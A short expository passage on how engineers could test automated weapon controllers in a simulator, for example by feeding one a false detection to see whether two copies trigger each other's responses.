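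Studying weapon controllers would require their actual software. Engineers could connect two controllers to a simulator, feed one a false detection and vary the delay before each response. Rival countries won't share their software, so each would have to guess how the other's weapons react. But a military could start by connecting two copies of its own software to see whether they trigger each other's responses.
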